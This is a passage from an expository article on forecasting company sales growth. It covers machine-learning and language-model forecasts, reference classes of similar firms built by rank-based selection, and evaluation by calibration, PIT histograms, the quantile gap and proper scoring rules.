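Nearly all the effects were statistically significant, but with 1.2 million observations even a tiny effect can be. Annual growth rates in the sample had a standard deviation of 39 points, so a 3-point difference between the most and least profitable firms hardly changes a forecast. Inventory and hiring were more useful predictors, probably because managers stock up and hire when they expect to sell more.

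Economic conditions mattered far more to the model's accuracy than the characteristics of individual firms. Removing forecasts of industry, local and national growth would have raised the model's error by 3.8% of the benchmark. Removing firms' characteristics, such as size, age and profitability, would have raised it by only 0.3%. Most of the model's advantage therefore came from anticipating good and bad years for firms in general, which does little to identify the fast growers among them.

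The result also depends on which economic forecasts the test used for 2020. Silva and Moreira predicted that year's sales with forecasts from June, when the pandemic was already under way. With the forecasts available in December 2019, the model would have done 1.7% worse in 2020 than the benchmark.

### Machine learning and language models

Linear regressions can miss complicated relationships between variables, and they can't process what managers say. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried to overcome both limits.

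Johnson, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Forecasting of Complete Financial Statements with Forma*, trained a small neural network, Forma, on the accounts of US non-financial firms up to 2009. It forecasts 78 accounting items, including sales, from one to 20 quarters ahead. In tests on 2010 to 2024, Forma explained 28.9% of the variation in changes in these items. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, explained 27.2%. A simple rule under which every item drifts back toward its normal level explained 18.3%, so most of the predictability came from this drift. These scores cover all 78 items, each scaled by the size of the firm's balance sheet, and are not comparable with the R² for sales growth in earlier studies.

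All the models got worse at longer horizons, but Forma's accuracy fell less than the random forest's. Forma explained 39.0% of the variation one quarter ahead and 22.5% 20 quarters ahead, while the random forest fell from 39.8% to 19.3%.

Johnson and colleagues also gave three language models the same anonymized accounts. On a smaller sample, the best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, explained 18.6% of the variation, while Forma explained 29.9%. Opus's score fell from 32.5% one quarter ahead to 7.8% 20 quarters ahead. The test favored the language models because their training data probably included some of the companies' later results. But their average absolute errors were only about 4% to 6% larger than Forma's. They may have been forecasting the median outcome, which scores poorly on squared errors when a few firms change a great deal.

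Language models did better when they could read company documents. In *CAME*, Wu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) forecast the next quarter's sales of 12 large technology companies, using 28 quarters for each. Their system, CAME, starts with a statistical forecast and adjusts it using evidence that a language model extracts from earnings calls and filings. The table gives the average error as a percentage of sales. Guidance is the company's own published forecast.

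| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Language model given past sales | 9.8% |
| General-purpose time-series models | 9.6% to 9.7% |
| Statistical forecast, including guidance where available | 7.0% |
| Language model given past sales and guidance | 6.6% |
| CAME | 5.9% |

CAME's error was 15% lower than the statistical forecast's, and it was also lower on the last eight quarters, which the researchers had held back while designing the system. Still, an error of 5.9% is large compared with a quarter's growth. If a company's sales are about to rise from $100 billion to $105 billion, an error of that size means forecasting a 1% fall or an 11% rise. The sample consists of large, closely followed companies, which are probably easier to forecast than most.

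Other recent results are similar. *Multimodal deep learning for multi-horizon corporate revenue forecasting*, a thesis on 155 companies that stayed in the S&P 500 throughout the study period, reports an average error of 9.3% for the next quarter's sales and larger errors up to four quarters ahead. *Forecasting Company Fundamentals* (Divo et al., 2025) compares 24 models and finds that deep learning beat classical methods, but human analysts were about as accurate as the automatic forecasts.

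For earnings, the gains from machine learning are of similar size. *Interpretable machine learning for earnings forecasts* (Hess, Simon and Weibels) improved one-year forecasts by an average of 11% over the best traditional linear model. *Estimating profitability decomposition frameworks via machine learning* (Binz, Schipper and Standridge, 2025) also found that nonlinear models predicted profitability better than linear ones. But language models have not clearly overtaken analysts. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), the strongest models beat the median analyst's forecast of earnings per share in only 40% to 43% of cases.

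### Real predictability and overconfident forecasts

Growth is partly predictable, but many forecasts differ from one another far more than the evidence justifies. A forecast should stay close to the average when there is little information, so forecasts should vary less than outcomes. When forecasts make the best use of the available information, their standard deviation equals that of the outcomes multiplied by the square root of R².

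In Chan and colleagues' data, earnings growth over the five years to 1998 ranged from −11.5% to 40.1% a year for the middle 80% of firms, a span of about 52 points. With an R² of 3.1%, the middle 80% of forecasts should span about 18% of that, or 9 points. At the end of 1999, analysts' forecasts spanned 31 points, from 8.9% to 40%. By this rough estimate, that is more than three times the spread their information justified.

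Sales forecasts can reasonably differ more from the average. Sales growth for the middle 80% of firms spanned 34 points over the same five years, so with an R² of 11.8%, forecasts should span about 12 points. If average growth were 10%, most forecasts would fall between about 4% and 16%. Silva and Moreira's forecasts varied even less relative to actual growth, with a standard deviation of only 8 points in the test years, compared with 37 for actual growth rates.

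A point forecast also doesn't show how wrong it might be. Johnson and colleagues' network produces a range for each forecast, but the ranges were somewhat too wide. The 90% ranges contained the outcome 93.7% of the time, and the 50% ranges contained it 72.6% of the time. Ranges that are too wide are less useful than accurate ones, but they don't make a forecast look more certain than it is.

The range should also be wider for some companies than for others, and a forecaster can often tell in advance which ones need a wide range. In *Forecasting Revenue with its Customer-Base Drivers* (2026), 21 company characteristics explained between 40% and 48% of the differences between companies in forecast error for total sales, depending on the forecasting model. For forecasts of weekly sales by customer group, the number of orders and the variability of past sales were among the most informative characteristics.

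### Which difficulties more data could reduce

Better economic forecasts would improve predictions of firms' growth, but only up to a point. Silva and Moreira fitted their model using the actual growth of each firm's industry, municipality and country, which no forecaster could have known in advance, and it still explained at most 16% of the variation in firms' growth. Industry growth was the most useful variable in the model, but it reduced the error of real forecasts by only 0.2% because it is itself hard to forecast.

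Some of the remaining variation in growth comes from sudden shocks, which cannot be predicted from past accounts. Between December 2019 and June 2020, Portugal's central bank cut its forecast for 2020 export growth from 2.6% to −25.3%. More company data would not have predicted the pandemic, but after it began, timely economic data improved Silva and Moreira's forecasts.

Data on orders, prices and returning customers can show that a company is losing business to competitors before its annual accounts do. Managers see much of this data first, which may explain why their sales guidance is so useful. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the statistical forecast missed by 4.1% when a company had published a numerical sales forecast and by 14.4% when it had given no guidance, although companies that publish forecasts may also have steadier sales. Where there was no guidance, evidence from company documents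 helped to cut the error to 8.6%. Such data are most useful over a few quarters and reveal little about a product that a rival will launch in four years.

Mergers are easier to account for in past data than in forecasts. If a database separated the sales a company acquired from the sales it generated itself, cases such as AOL's merger with Time Warner would no longer look like extraordinary growth. An analyst can also add the effect of an announced merger to a forecast, but nobody outside a company can reliably predict which businesses it will buy over the next ten years.

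Changes in accounting rules are the easiest problem to fix. Suppose a travel agency sells $100 million of tickets and keeps $10 million in commission. If it switches from reporting the full ticket price as sales to reporting only the commission, its sales appear to fall by 90% although the business has not changed. Companies often restate the previous year's figures under the new rule, and a database that calculates growth from the restated figures avoids this false drop.

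## Building a reference class from similar firms

A firm's accounts can help a forecaster choose which past cases to learn from, though not predict the firm's exact future growth rate. The choice involves Venn's trade-off between a large class and a class of similar firms, which Mauboussin and colleagues summarize as "You trade sample size for specificity."

### Many cases or similar ones

Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of growing by more than 20% a year, and a forecaster estimates that chance from n similar cases. The standard error, which measures the typical sampling error, is √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ n). With 20 cases it is 6.7 percentage points, so an estimate of 5% or 15% would not be unusual, and there is a 12% chance that the class contains no firm growing that fast. With 1,000 cases the standard error is about 1 percentage point.

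The formula assumes independent cases, but the same company usually appears in a class many times. In Mauboussin and Callahan's sample of firms with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion, each company appears more than eight times on average. If 1,000 cases held only as much information as 250 independent ones, the standard error would be 1.9 points.

Adding more cases reduces the sampling error but brings in firms that resemble the company less. The figures below are invented, and they assume that the company's true chance of fast growth is 10% and that the average chance across the class rises as less similar firms are added.

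| Cases in the class | True chance among them | Error from dissimilar firms | Sampling error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 0 points | 6.7 points | 6.7 points |
| 100 | 11% | 1 point | 3.1 points | 3.3 points |
| 1,000 | 14% | 4 points | 1.1 points | 4.1 points |

The class of 100 does best here, although its members differ slightly from the firm. In practice, a forecaster doesn't know the values in the second column and has to find the best size by testing. Theising requires at least 20 members and tests classes that contain 1%, 2.5% or 5% of all candidates. Analysts who value a company by comparing it with its peers often use far fewer firms. A method that Knudsen and colleagues proposed in 2017 picks six. With six cases, an estimate of a 10% chance has a standard error of 12 percentage points.

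### Which past cases qualify

Theising and colleagues developed a formal procedure for finding similar firms with one reference variable. Theising's (2024) dissertation, *Statistical Methods for Large Financial Data Sets*, extends the procedure to several reference variables.

The forecaster is at the end of year t and wants to know how much firm i will grow over a horizon of h years. Each candidate is a firm-year, meaning some firm j as it stood in some earlier year s. A firm-year can enter the candidate set if it meets two conditions on dates:

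- s + h ≤ t, so that the candidate's growth over the following h years is already known.
- s ≥ t − h − w + 1, so that the candidate falls within a window of w years.

For a forecast made at the end of 2018 with a 30-year window, the candidates date from 1988 to 2017 for a one-year horizon and from 1979 to 2008 for a ten-year horizon. The ten-year forecast has to use older cases because, for example, a firm's growth in the ten years after 2012 is not yet known. A candidate must also have data on the reference variables. The rules don't exclude the firm's own past, so 3M in 1995 can be a candidate for 3M in 2018.

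The forecaster then measures the distance between each candidate and the firm on the reference variables and keeps the closest candidates. The candidates' later growth plays no part in the selection. Once the class is complete, its members' growth rates become the forecast:

F(y) = (number of members that grew by y or less) ÷ (number of members)

The formula needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, which is an advantage because sales growth has a tall peak and fat tails. But a small class gives only coarse probabilities, since with 20 members every probability is a multiple of 5%.

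### Two assumptions

The forecast is sound only if similar firms have similar chances of growth. Theising therefore assumes that a continuous function maps a firm's reference variables to a distribution of future growth, so that a small change in the variables makes only a small change in the distribution.

Similar firms can have very different values on some variables. Take two companies worth $100 million each, one with a profit of $100,000 and the other with a loss of $100,000. They are nearly identical, but their price-to-earnings ratios are +1,000 and −1,000, at opposite ends of any ranking. A reference class built on that ratio would match the first company with highly priced, barely profitable firms and leave out the second.

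A more common problem is that the reference variable leaves out something important. A class of firms with an operating margin of 15%, for example, can include both steady water companies and erratic drug makers. A forecast from this class may be right on average but wrong for each firm in it.

The procedure also assumes that the link between the variables and growth is stable over time. If it isn't, a firm-year from 1990 is a poor guide to 2018, however closely the figures match. The link can change when the same figure comes to describe a different kind of firm. For example, a price-to-earnings ratio of 12 was high for a US company in 1980 but low in 1999.

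The economy can also change, and companies now invest more in intangible assets such as software, brands and patents. According to Morgan Stanley's summary of Counterpoint Global's *The Impact of Intangibles on Base Rates* (2021), the US companies and industries that rely most on such assets have had faster and more widely spread sales growth. A forecast for a software company based on manufacturers from the 1980s would then be too low, and its range too narrow. Mauboussin and Callahan call base rates "dynamic distributions" for reasons like this.

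A shorter window reduces this risk but leaves fewer cases. In one of Theising's applications, a 30-year window gave 109,792 candidates and a ten-year window gave 27,346. A class with 1% of the candidates would have 1,098 members with the longer window and 273 with the shorter one.

### Size classes and their edges

Mauboussin and Callahan's 2015 tables sort firm-years by inflation-adjusted sales into eleven fixed classes, made up of ten equal groups (deciles) and one for the largest 1%. The 2016 edition keeps the deciles but changes the eleventh class to companies with sales above $50 billion. Eleven classes and four horizons give 44 sets of base rates.

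The drawback is that every firm in a decile gets the same forecast, and the forecast jumps between one decile and the next. In the 2016 tables, the smallest decile ends at sales of $325 million. The next table compares a company below that cutoff with one above it, using growth per year over three years.

| | Sales of $320 million | Sales of $330 million |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class | Up to $325 million | $325 million to $700 million |
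| Median growth | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Standard deviation | 40.0 points | 15.9 points |
| Chance that sales shrink | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Chance of growth above 45% | 11.3% | 2.9% |

The estimated chance of growth above 45% is about three quarters lower for a company with $330 million in sales than for one with $320 million. No real difference between the two companies could justify that gap. The company with $320 million is grouped with firms that have $20 million in sales and separated from firms that have $340 million, even though the larger firms are much more similar to it.

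Any method that divides firms into fixed groups, including grouping by industry code, can separate a firm from some of its closest peers. Theising and colleagues illustrate this with a clustering algorithm, which sorts points into groups by closeness. A point on the border of one cluster can lie closer to members of another than to most members of its own.

In their 2026 reports, Mauboussin and Callahan instead choose firms whose sales fall within a band around the company's own. For a company with sales of $10 billion, they use firms with sales of $8 billion to $12 billion, which gives 4,385 cases. A band puts the company well inside its class, but the forecaster has to choose its width. For OpenAI, which had sales of $3.7 billion in 2024, the band of $2 billion to $5 billion runs from 46% below its sales to 35% above.

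### Nearest neighbors in rank

Theising and colleagues build a separate class around each firm, using ranks:

1. Put the firm among the candidates and rank them all on the reference variable, from lowest to highest.
2. For each candidate, calculate how many places its rank is from the firm's.
3. Keep the chosen fraction of candidates, for example 2.5%, with the smallest differences.

With 109,792 candidates, a 2.5% class has about 2,745 members, half of them ranked just below the firm and half just above. Two firms that are ten places apart share almost all of their members, so their forecasts are almost the same. (The formula in the published method has the inverse of the distribution function where the function itself belongs. The function gives a firm's percentile rank, which is what the method needs.)

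Ranks are useful because company data contain extreme values. The median operating margin in the US data is 6.0%, but the mean is −403%, because firms with almost no sales can have losses many times larger than their sales. A company with sales of $1 million that spends $50 million on research has a margin of about −5,000%. That margin would distort any distance measured in percentage points, but in a ranking it only puts the company in last place.

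If the reference class instead includes all firms with a margin within one percentage point of the company's, its size varies with the company's margin. Between the median and the upper quartile, this class holds about 8% of all cases on average, but among the most unprofitable firms it might hold almost none. Selecting firms by rank keeps the size constant, but the members are less alike where cases are sparse.

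Firms near either end of the ranking also have too few neighbors on one side to be at the center of their class. If a firm ranks within the top 1.25% of candidates, a 2.5% class is the top 2.5%. The company with the highest sales is therefore compared only with smaller firms. Since smaller firms have more variable sales, the class probably overstates how much the largest company's sales could change.

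Selecting a fixed fraction of cases can also produce a reference class that doesn't match the natural groups in the data. Theising gives the example of a firm with only 20 very similar cases, for which the procedure might select 25 and so include five that are less informative. The procedure can also exclude similar cases, for example by keeping only half of 2,000 that are almost equally similar.

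In the backtest by Theising and colleagues, centering the class on the firm did not clearly improve the forecasts when both methods used sales as the reference variable. The size deciles did slightly better at one, three and five years and slightly worse at ten. The choice of variable mattered much more. But the test was not well suited to finding errors near the edges of a decile, because it pooled the results for all firms. In the smallest decile, the forecast may be too low for firms with $20 million in sales and too high for those with $320 million, and the two errors can cancel out.

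The two methods can give very different forecasts when they also use different variables. Theising compares them for Amazon in 2018, when it had sales of $232.9 billion. Of the firms closest to Amazon in operating-margin change over six years, 3.5% had grown by more than 45% in the following year, compared with none of the largest 1% of firms by sales.

Neither figure is a good estimate for Amazon. The margin class includes many small firms, whose sales can easily grow by half in a year, so 3.5% is probably too high. The percentages for the largest 1% imply a class of only 181 cases. Even if those cases were independent, finding no fast grower among them would be consistent with a true chance of up to about 1.6%.

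### Combining several variables

A firm can be similar to Amazon in size, profitability or past growth, and a class based on one of these variables leaves out the others. Theising tests several ways to combine the variables, all of which start from ranks.

- **Union** builds a separate class for each variable and keeps every candidate that appears in at least one. Its members resemble the firm in at least one respect.
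- **Intersection** also builds a class for each variable but keeps only the candidates that appear in all of them. Its members resemble the firm in every respect.
- **Least absolute rank deviation** adds up each candidate's rank differences over all the variables and keeps the candidates with the smallest totals. A large difference on one variable can be offset by a small one on another.

On a chart of firms' ranks on two variables, with the firm being forecast in the middle, the union forms a cross, the intersection forms a square, and the firms with the least absolute rank deviation form a diamond.

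Taking the union or intersection of several classes changes the size of the final class. If two variables are unrelated, two classes that each contain 5% of the candidates share only 0.25% of them, or about 274 of 109,792. Theising therefore offers a size correction for the intersection that multiplies the starting fraction by the number of variables, up to a limit of 25%. With two unrelated variables, each starting class then holds 10% of the candidates, and the overlap is about 1%. With five, each holds 25%, and the overlap falls to about 0.1%, or 107 cases. For the union, the correction divides the starting fraction by the number of variables.

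The union has a practical advantage when data are missing, because a candidate without a share price can still enter the reference class through its past sales growth. The intersection and the least absolute rank deviation both need every variable for every candidate.

### An example with ten firms

The firms and figures in this example are invented. The target, the company to forecast, has grown by 4% a year and has an operating margin of 11%. The ranks run from 1 (lowest) to 11 because they cover the ten candidates and the target. Each rank difference is the number of places between a candidate and the target.

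| Firm | Past growth (rank) | Margin (rank) | Rank difference, growth | Rank difference, margin | Total | Later growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 4% (4) | 11% (8) | – | – | – | ? |
| A | 5% (5) | 8% (6) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4% |
| B | 1% (2) | 10% (7) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3% |
| C | 2% (3) | −30% (1) | 1 | 7 | 8 | −15% |
| D | 6% (6) | −8% (2) | 2 | 6 | 8 | 12% |
| E | 60% (11) | 12% (9) | 7 | 1 | 8 | 35% |
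| F | 25% (10) | 14% (10) | 6 | 2 | 8 | 18% |
| G | 8% (7) | 7% (5) | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6% |
| H | 9% (8) | 19% (11) | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7% |
| I | −12% (1) | 1% (3) | 3 | 5 | 8 | −4% |
| J | 14% (9) | 3% (4) | 5 | 4 | 9 | 9% |

Each single-variable class takes the four nearest firms. For past growth they are A, B, C and D, and for margin they are A, B, E and F. The methods then select the following firms, without any size correction:

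| Method | Firms selected | Range of later growth | Median later growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | A, B | 3% to 4% | 3.5% |
| Union | A, B, C, D, E, F | −15% to 35% | 8% |
| Least absolute rank deviation | A, B, G, H | 3% to 7% | 5% |

All the methods select A and B. The union adds firms that match the target on one variable but differ widely on the other. Firm C has grown at almost the same rate as the target but loses 30 cents on every dollar of sales, while E has a similar margin but has been growing by 60% a year. The least absolute rank deviation excludes these firms and selects G and H, which are moderately close on both variables but not among the nearest four on either.

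With the size correction, the union takes two firms per variable, A and C for growth and B and E for margin. This makes it as large as the four-firm class from the least absolute rank deviation, and the two classes share only A and B. The union's range of growth rates is still much wider because C and E remain in it.

Ranks also don't show how far apart the firms are. Firms G and I are both three places from the target in past growth, but G's growth rate differs from the target's by 4 percentage points and I's by 16. This matters a lot with only ten candidates, but mostly at the extremes with 100,000.

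The later growth rates in this example are also invented, so real data may not follow the same pattern. But the example shows why a union tends to give a wider forecast. When few candidates match on more than one variable, the union is close to an average of the separate single-variable forecasts. The union protects the forecaster against relying on the wrong variable, but it makes little use of the firm's particular combination of characteristics. Even so, it produced the best results at every horizon in Theising's backtest.

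### Principal components

Adding variables creates a further problem because many of them measure nearly the same thing. Sales, total assets and shareholder equity all rise with company size. A forecaster who sums the rank differences on these variables and on operating margin would in effect count size three times and profitability once.

Theising addresses this by computing principal components before selecting any firms. Principal components are new variables, each a weighted sum of the original ones. They are uncorrelated, and the first captures as much of the variation between firms as possible, the second as much of the rest as possible, and so on. A few components can therefore replace a long list of variables.

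With two variables the calculation is simple. Suppose past sales growth over three years and over five years have a correlation of 0.8. After rescaling each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the components are:

first component = (three-year growth + five-year growth) ÷ √2

second component = (three-year growth − five-year growth) ÷ √2

The two components have variances of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the first accounts for 90% of the total variation. The first component measures how fast the firm has grown in general, and the second measures whether growth has recently sped up or slowed down. A firm one standard deviation above average on both variables scores 1.41 on the first component and 0 on the second.

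With more variables, a computer calculates the weights from the table of correlations. In some versions, Theising first limits the influence of extreme values by converting the data to ranks, taking fifth roots, or dropping candidates in the top or bottom 2.5% on any variable. The forecaster then keeps two or three components, enough components to account for 75% or 90% of the variation, or every component with more than average variance. Finally, the forecaster ranks the candidates on each component and combines the ranks by union, intersection or least absolute rank deviation.

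Theising's one-year forecast for 3M, made from the company's 2018 accounts, used nine variables:

- sales
- total assets
- shareholder equity
- operating margin
- price-to-book ratio
- price-to-earnings ratio
- beta, which measures how strongly a share's price moves with the market
- sales growth over the past year
- the operating-margin change over the past year

The data contained 271,548 earlier firm-years. Restricting them to a 30-year window and to complete data on all nine variables left 109,792 candidates. Theising converted the variables to ranks, computed three components, selected the nearest third of a percent of candidates on each component, and took the union of the three resulting classes.

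Three classes of that size would have 1,098 members in total if none overlapped, and their union had 1,074. So at least 97% of the firms described as "similar to 3M" resembled it on only one of the three components and could be quite unlike it on the other two. This is the union's cross-shaped pattern on a large scale.

Another limitation of principal components is that they capture the combinations of variables on which firms differ most, whether or not those combinations are related to growth. Since three of the nine variables measure size, the first component probably reflects size to a large extent. A forecaster who keeps only the components with the most variation could discard the best predictor of growth.

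### Weighting instead of selecting

All these methods give equal weight to every case in the class and none to the rest. Mauboussin and colleagues describe an alternative by Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, who also ran the experiment with private equity investors. They start with a large, unbiased class and give more weight to the cases that most resemble the one at hand. An investor judging a cash merger could keep all past mergers in the class but give more weight to the cash deals, since these have tended to do better than deals paid for in shares.

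Weighting cases by similarity reduces the conflict between size and similarity but does not remove it. A standard formula for the effective number of cases is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a class has 1,000 independent cases, of which the 100 most similar have a weight of 1 and the other 900 a weight of 0.1. The effective number is 190² ÷ 109, or about 331. The standard error of an estimated 10% chance is then 1.6 percentage points, compared with 3 for the 100 similar cases alone and 1 for all 1,000 with equal weights. The 900 less similar cases still make up almost half of the total weight, 90 out of 190, so the forecaster has to judge whether they are similar enough to justify that weight. Theising proposes a similarity-weighted average of the members' growth rates as a subject for further study.

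## Judging a reference class by calibration and sharpness

A forecaster can compare ways of choosing similar firms by testing them on past forecasts. But a reference class gives a distribution of growth rates, and each firm grows at only one rate. If a class gives a 10% chance of growth above 20% and the firm then grows by 25%, the forecast may still have been right, because one firm in ten should grow by more than 20%. Only a large number of forecasts can show whether the probabilities match what happens.

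The backtests by Theising and colleagues and by Theising follow four steps:

1. Take a firm as it stood in some past year and build its class from cases whose growth was already known by then.
2. Look up how much the firm went on to grow, and find the share of the class that grew by that much or less. If the firm grew by 8% and 620 of the 1,000 members grew by 8% or less, the share is 0.62.
3. Repeat this for every firm and year with enough data.
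4. Check whether the shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Statisticians call this share the probability integral transform, or PIT value, and the idea goes back at least to Karl Pearson in 1933. A PIT value below 0.10 means the firm finished in the slowest-growing tenth of its class. If the forecasts are right, 10% of firms should have values below 0.10, another 10% should have values between 0.10 and 0.20, and so on up to 1. Forecasts with evenly spread PIT values are calibrated, meaning that outcomes occur as often as the forecasts imply.

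Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) explain in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* that a histogram of the values can also show what is wrong with a forecast. A U shape, with too many firms near 0 or 1, often means the forecast ranges are too narrow. A hump in the middle means the ranges are too wide, and a slope means the forecasts are consistently too high or too low. Theising compared 67,420 combinations of variables and settings at each horizon, too many to inspect by eye, and so needed a single number for each.

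### The quantile gap

That number is the quantile gap, which compares the PIT values with an even spread at the 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 99% quantiles. A tenth of the PIT values fall below the 10% quantile, so with an even spread it would be 0.10. The quantile gap is the sum of the nine distances between the actual and ideal quantiles.

Suppose that firms' growth follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, but the forecasts have the right average and a standard deviation of only 10. The quantiles would then be:

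| Quantile | Ideal value | Actual value | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| 5% | 0.050 | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.062 | 0.038 |
| 25% | 0.250 | 0.209 | 0.041 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| 75% | 0.750 | 0.791 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 0.900 | 0.938 | 0.038 |
| 95% | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.026 |
| 99% | 0.990 | 0.997 | 0.007 |

The quantile gap is 0.224. In the third row, outcomes to which the forecasts gave a 6.2% chance happened 10% of the time. The largest possible gap is 4.5, which would occur if every firm grew more slowly than its entire class. All the PIT values would then be 0, so the distances would equal the nine ideal values, which sum to 4.5.

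Dividing the quantile gap by nine gives the average error. Theising's best one-year classes had a gap of 0.0045, or an average error of 0.05 percentage points. The market-wide class includes every candidate, not just similar firms. At its best, it had a gap of 0.0454 at one year and 0.2845 at ten, or average errors of 0.5 and 3.2 points.

Because of sampling error, even perfectly calibrated forecasts would have an average gap of about 0.007 over 100,000 independent cases and 0.004 over 300,000. A gap of 0.0045 is therefore about what perfectly calibrated forecasts would produce, and small differences among the leading methods may be noise.

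Theising chose the nine quantiles to emphasize the tails of the distribution, but the quantile gap is still insensitive to errors about rare outcomes. Suppose 1% of firms have outcomes that their classes gave a chance of 0.1% or less. Such outcomes are ten times as common as forecast, yet this adds only 0.009 to the gap. An investor who wants to know how often firms grow exceptionally fast should check the extreme quantiles separately.

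### Two test statistics, and why the tests don't help

Many uneven distributions also happen to have the right values at all nine quantiles. Both backtests therefore report two statistics that use the whole distribution. If G(x) is the share of PIT values that are at most x, and m is the number of cases, they are:

Kolmogorov-Smirnov = √m × the largest value of |G(x) − x|

Cramér-von Mises = m × the average value of (G(x) − x)², for x from 0 to 1

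The first depends only on the largest error, and the second depends on the errors at every point. In the example with the overly narrow forecasts, the largest error is 4.4 percentage points, at about x = 0.86, where G(x) is 0.82.

Statisticians normally use these statistics to test whether a difference could be due to chance. In the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a value above about 1.36 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. With 100 cases, the narrow forecasts would have a value of 0.44 and pass the test, although their ranges are a sixth too narrow. With 200,000 cases, the same forecasts would have a value of 19.7 and fail.

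The backtests had between 100,000 and 300,000 cases. With 200,000, a maximum difference of only 0.3 percentage points between forecast and observed frequencies is statistically significant, but no investor would care whether an event with a forecast chance of 10% happened 10.3% of the time. Theising and colleagues quote the statistician Joseph Berkson, who observed in 1938 that a large enough sample will reveal any difference, however small. They therefore used the statistics only to rank the methods.

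The tests would also reject good forecasts too often because firm-years are not independent. For example, a recession slows many firms in the same year. Even so, a few classes would have passed. One of Theising's one-year classes, based on past sales growth and past margin changes, had a Kolmogorov-Smirnov value of 0.72. But passing means little when the class is one of the best of tens of thousands.

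Rankings based on these statistics can mislead because the statistics grow with the number of cases. If two variables produce equally miscalibrated forecasts, but one has data for 300,000 cases and the other for 100,000, the first will have a Kolmogorov-Smirnov value 1.7 times as high and a Cramér-von Mises value three times as high. Variables with many missing values therefore look better calibrated than they are. The quantile gap doesn't have this bias, although its sampling error is larger when there are fewer cases.

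### What calibration misses

Calibration over all firms does not guarantee a useful forecast for any of them. Suppose half of all firms grow by about 0% and the other half by about 20%, each with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. One forecaster uses a class that mixes the groups equally. Another can tell the groups apart and compares each firm only with its own group.

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, with a quantile gap of 0. For the mixed class, the slow firms have PIT values mostly between 0 and 0.5 and the fast firms have values mostly between 0.5 and 1, so together they fill the whole range evenly. But the forecasts are very different:

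| | Mixed class | Own group, slow firm | Own group, fast firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of growth above 10% | 50% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| Median forecast | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| Middle 90% of outcomes | −6.4% to 26.4% | −8.2% to 8.2% | 11.8% to 28.2% |

The mixed class is wrong for every firm. Few firms grow at close to its median forecast of 10%, and it doesn't distinguish slow firms from fast ones. The quantile gap would be about 2.2, almost half the maximum, for the slow firms alone and for the fast firms alone, but the two errors cancel out when the test pools all firms.

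The forecasts based on a firm's own group are sharper, meaning their distributions are narrower. Sharpness depends only on the forecast, so a forecaster can measure it before knowing the outcome, for example by the width of the middle 90% of the distribution. It is valuable only if the forecast is also calibrated, since anyone can make a narrow forecast. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

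They demonstrated the problem with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts. In each case, the computer drew a number to represent current conditions, such as the state of the weather, and then an outcome that differed from it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. Four forecasters predicted the outcome:

- The ideal forecaster knew the current conditions and gave the correct distribution.
- The climatological forecaster ignored them and always gave the distribution of all outcomes, like a market-wide class.
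- The unfocused forecaster averaged the correct distribution with one that was 1 too high or 1 too low, at random.
- Hamill's forecaster, named after a meteorologist's example, chose at random among three incorrect distributions. One was too high, one was too low, and one was too wide.

| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% range | Width of the 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 |
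| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 |

All four forecasters had nearly flat PIT histograms, although the last two gave an incorrect forecast every time. A reference class could also have a nearly flat PIT histogram and still give incorrect forecasts.

Theising's method was almost perfectly calibrated across all firms, but its forecasts for Amazon seem to have been too low. Amazon grew far faster than its reference class in the first three years. In the next 20 years its growth was usually near the 75th percentile of the class and ranged between the median and the 90th percentile. If the forecasts had been right for Amazon and the years independent, the chance of 20 years in a row above the median would have been about one in a million. Amazon is famous because it succeeded, which makes the run less surprising, but it is still unlikely to be pure luck.

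### Scores that count both

A scoring rule is a formula that gives each forecast a penalty based on the outcome. The simplest is the Brier score for yes-or-no events, which is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. *Calibeating* (2022) uses an example where it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on the wet days and 0% on the dry ones, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has an average Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25.

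A scoring rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if any other report has a higher expected penalty. For example, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for 100%. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), the expected penalty would be 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so the forecaster could lower it by exaggerating.

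An improper rule can also rank the wrong forecaster first. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) simulated five forecasters, one of whom had the most information and used it correctly. A rule that rewards only high probability density at the outcome gave the best score to one who had the same information but was systematically pessimistic.

For growth rates, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It applies the Brier score to the question "Will growth be at most y?" for every possible value of y and adds up the results. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give an equivalent formula that is easier to apply to a reference class:

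CRPS = average distance between the members' growth and the firm's growth − ½ × average distance between two members drawn at random

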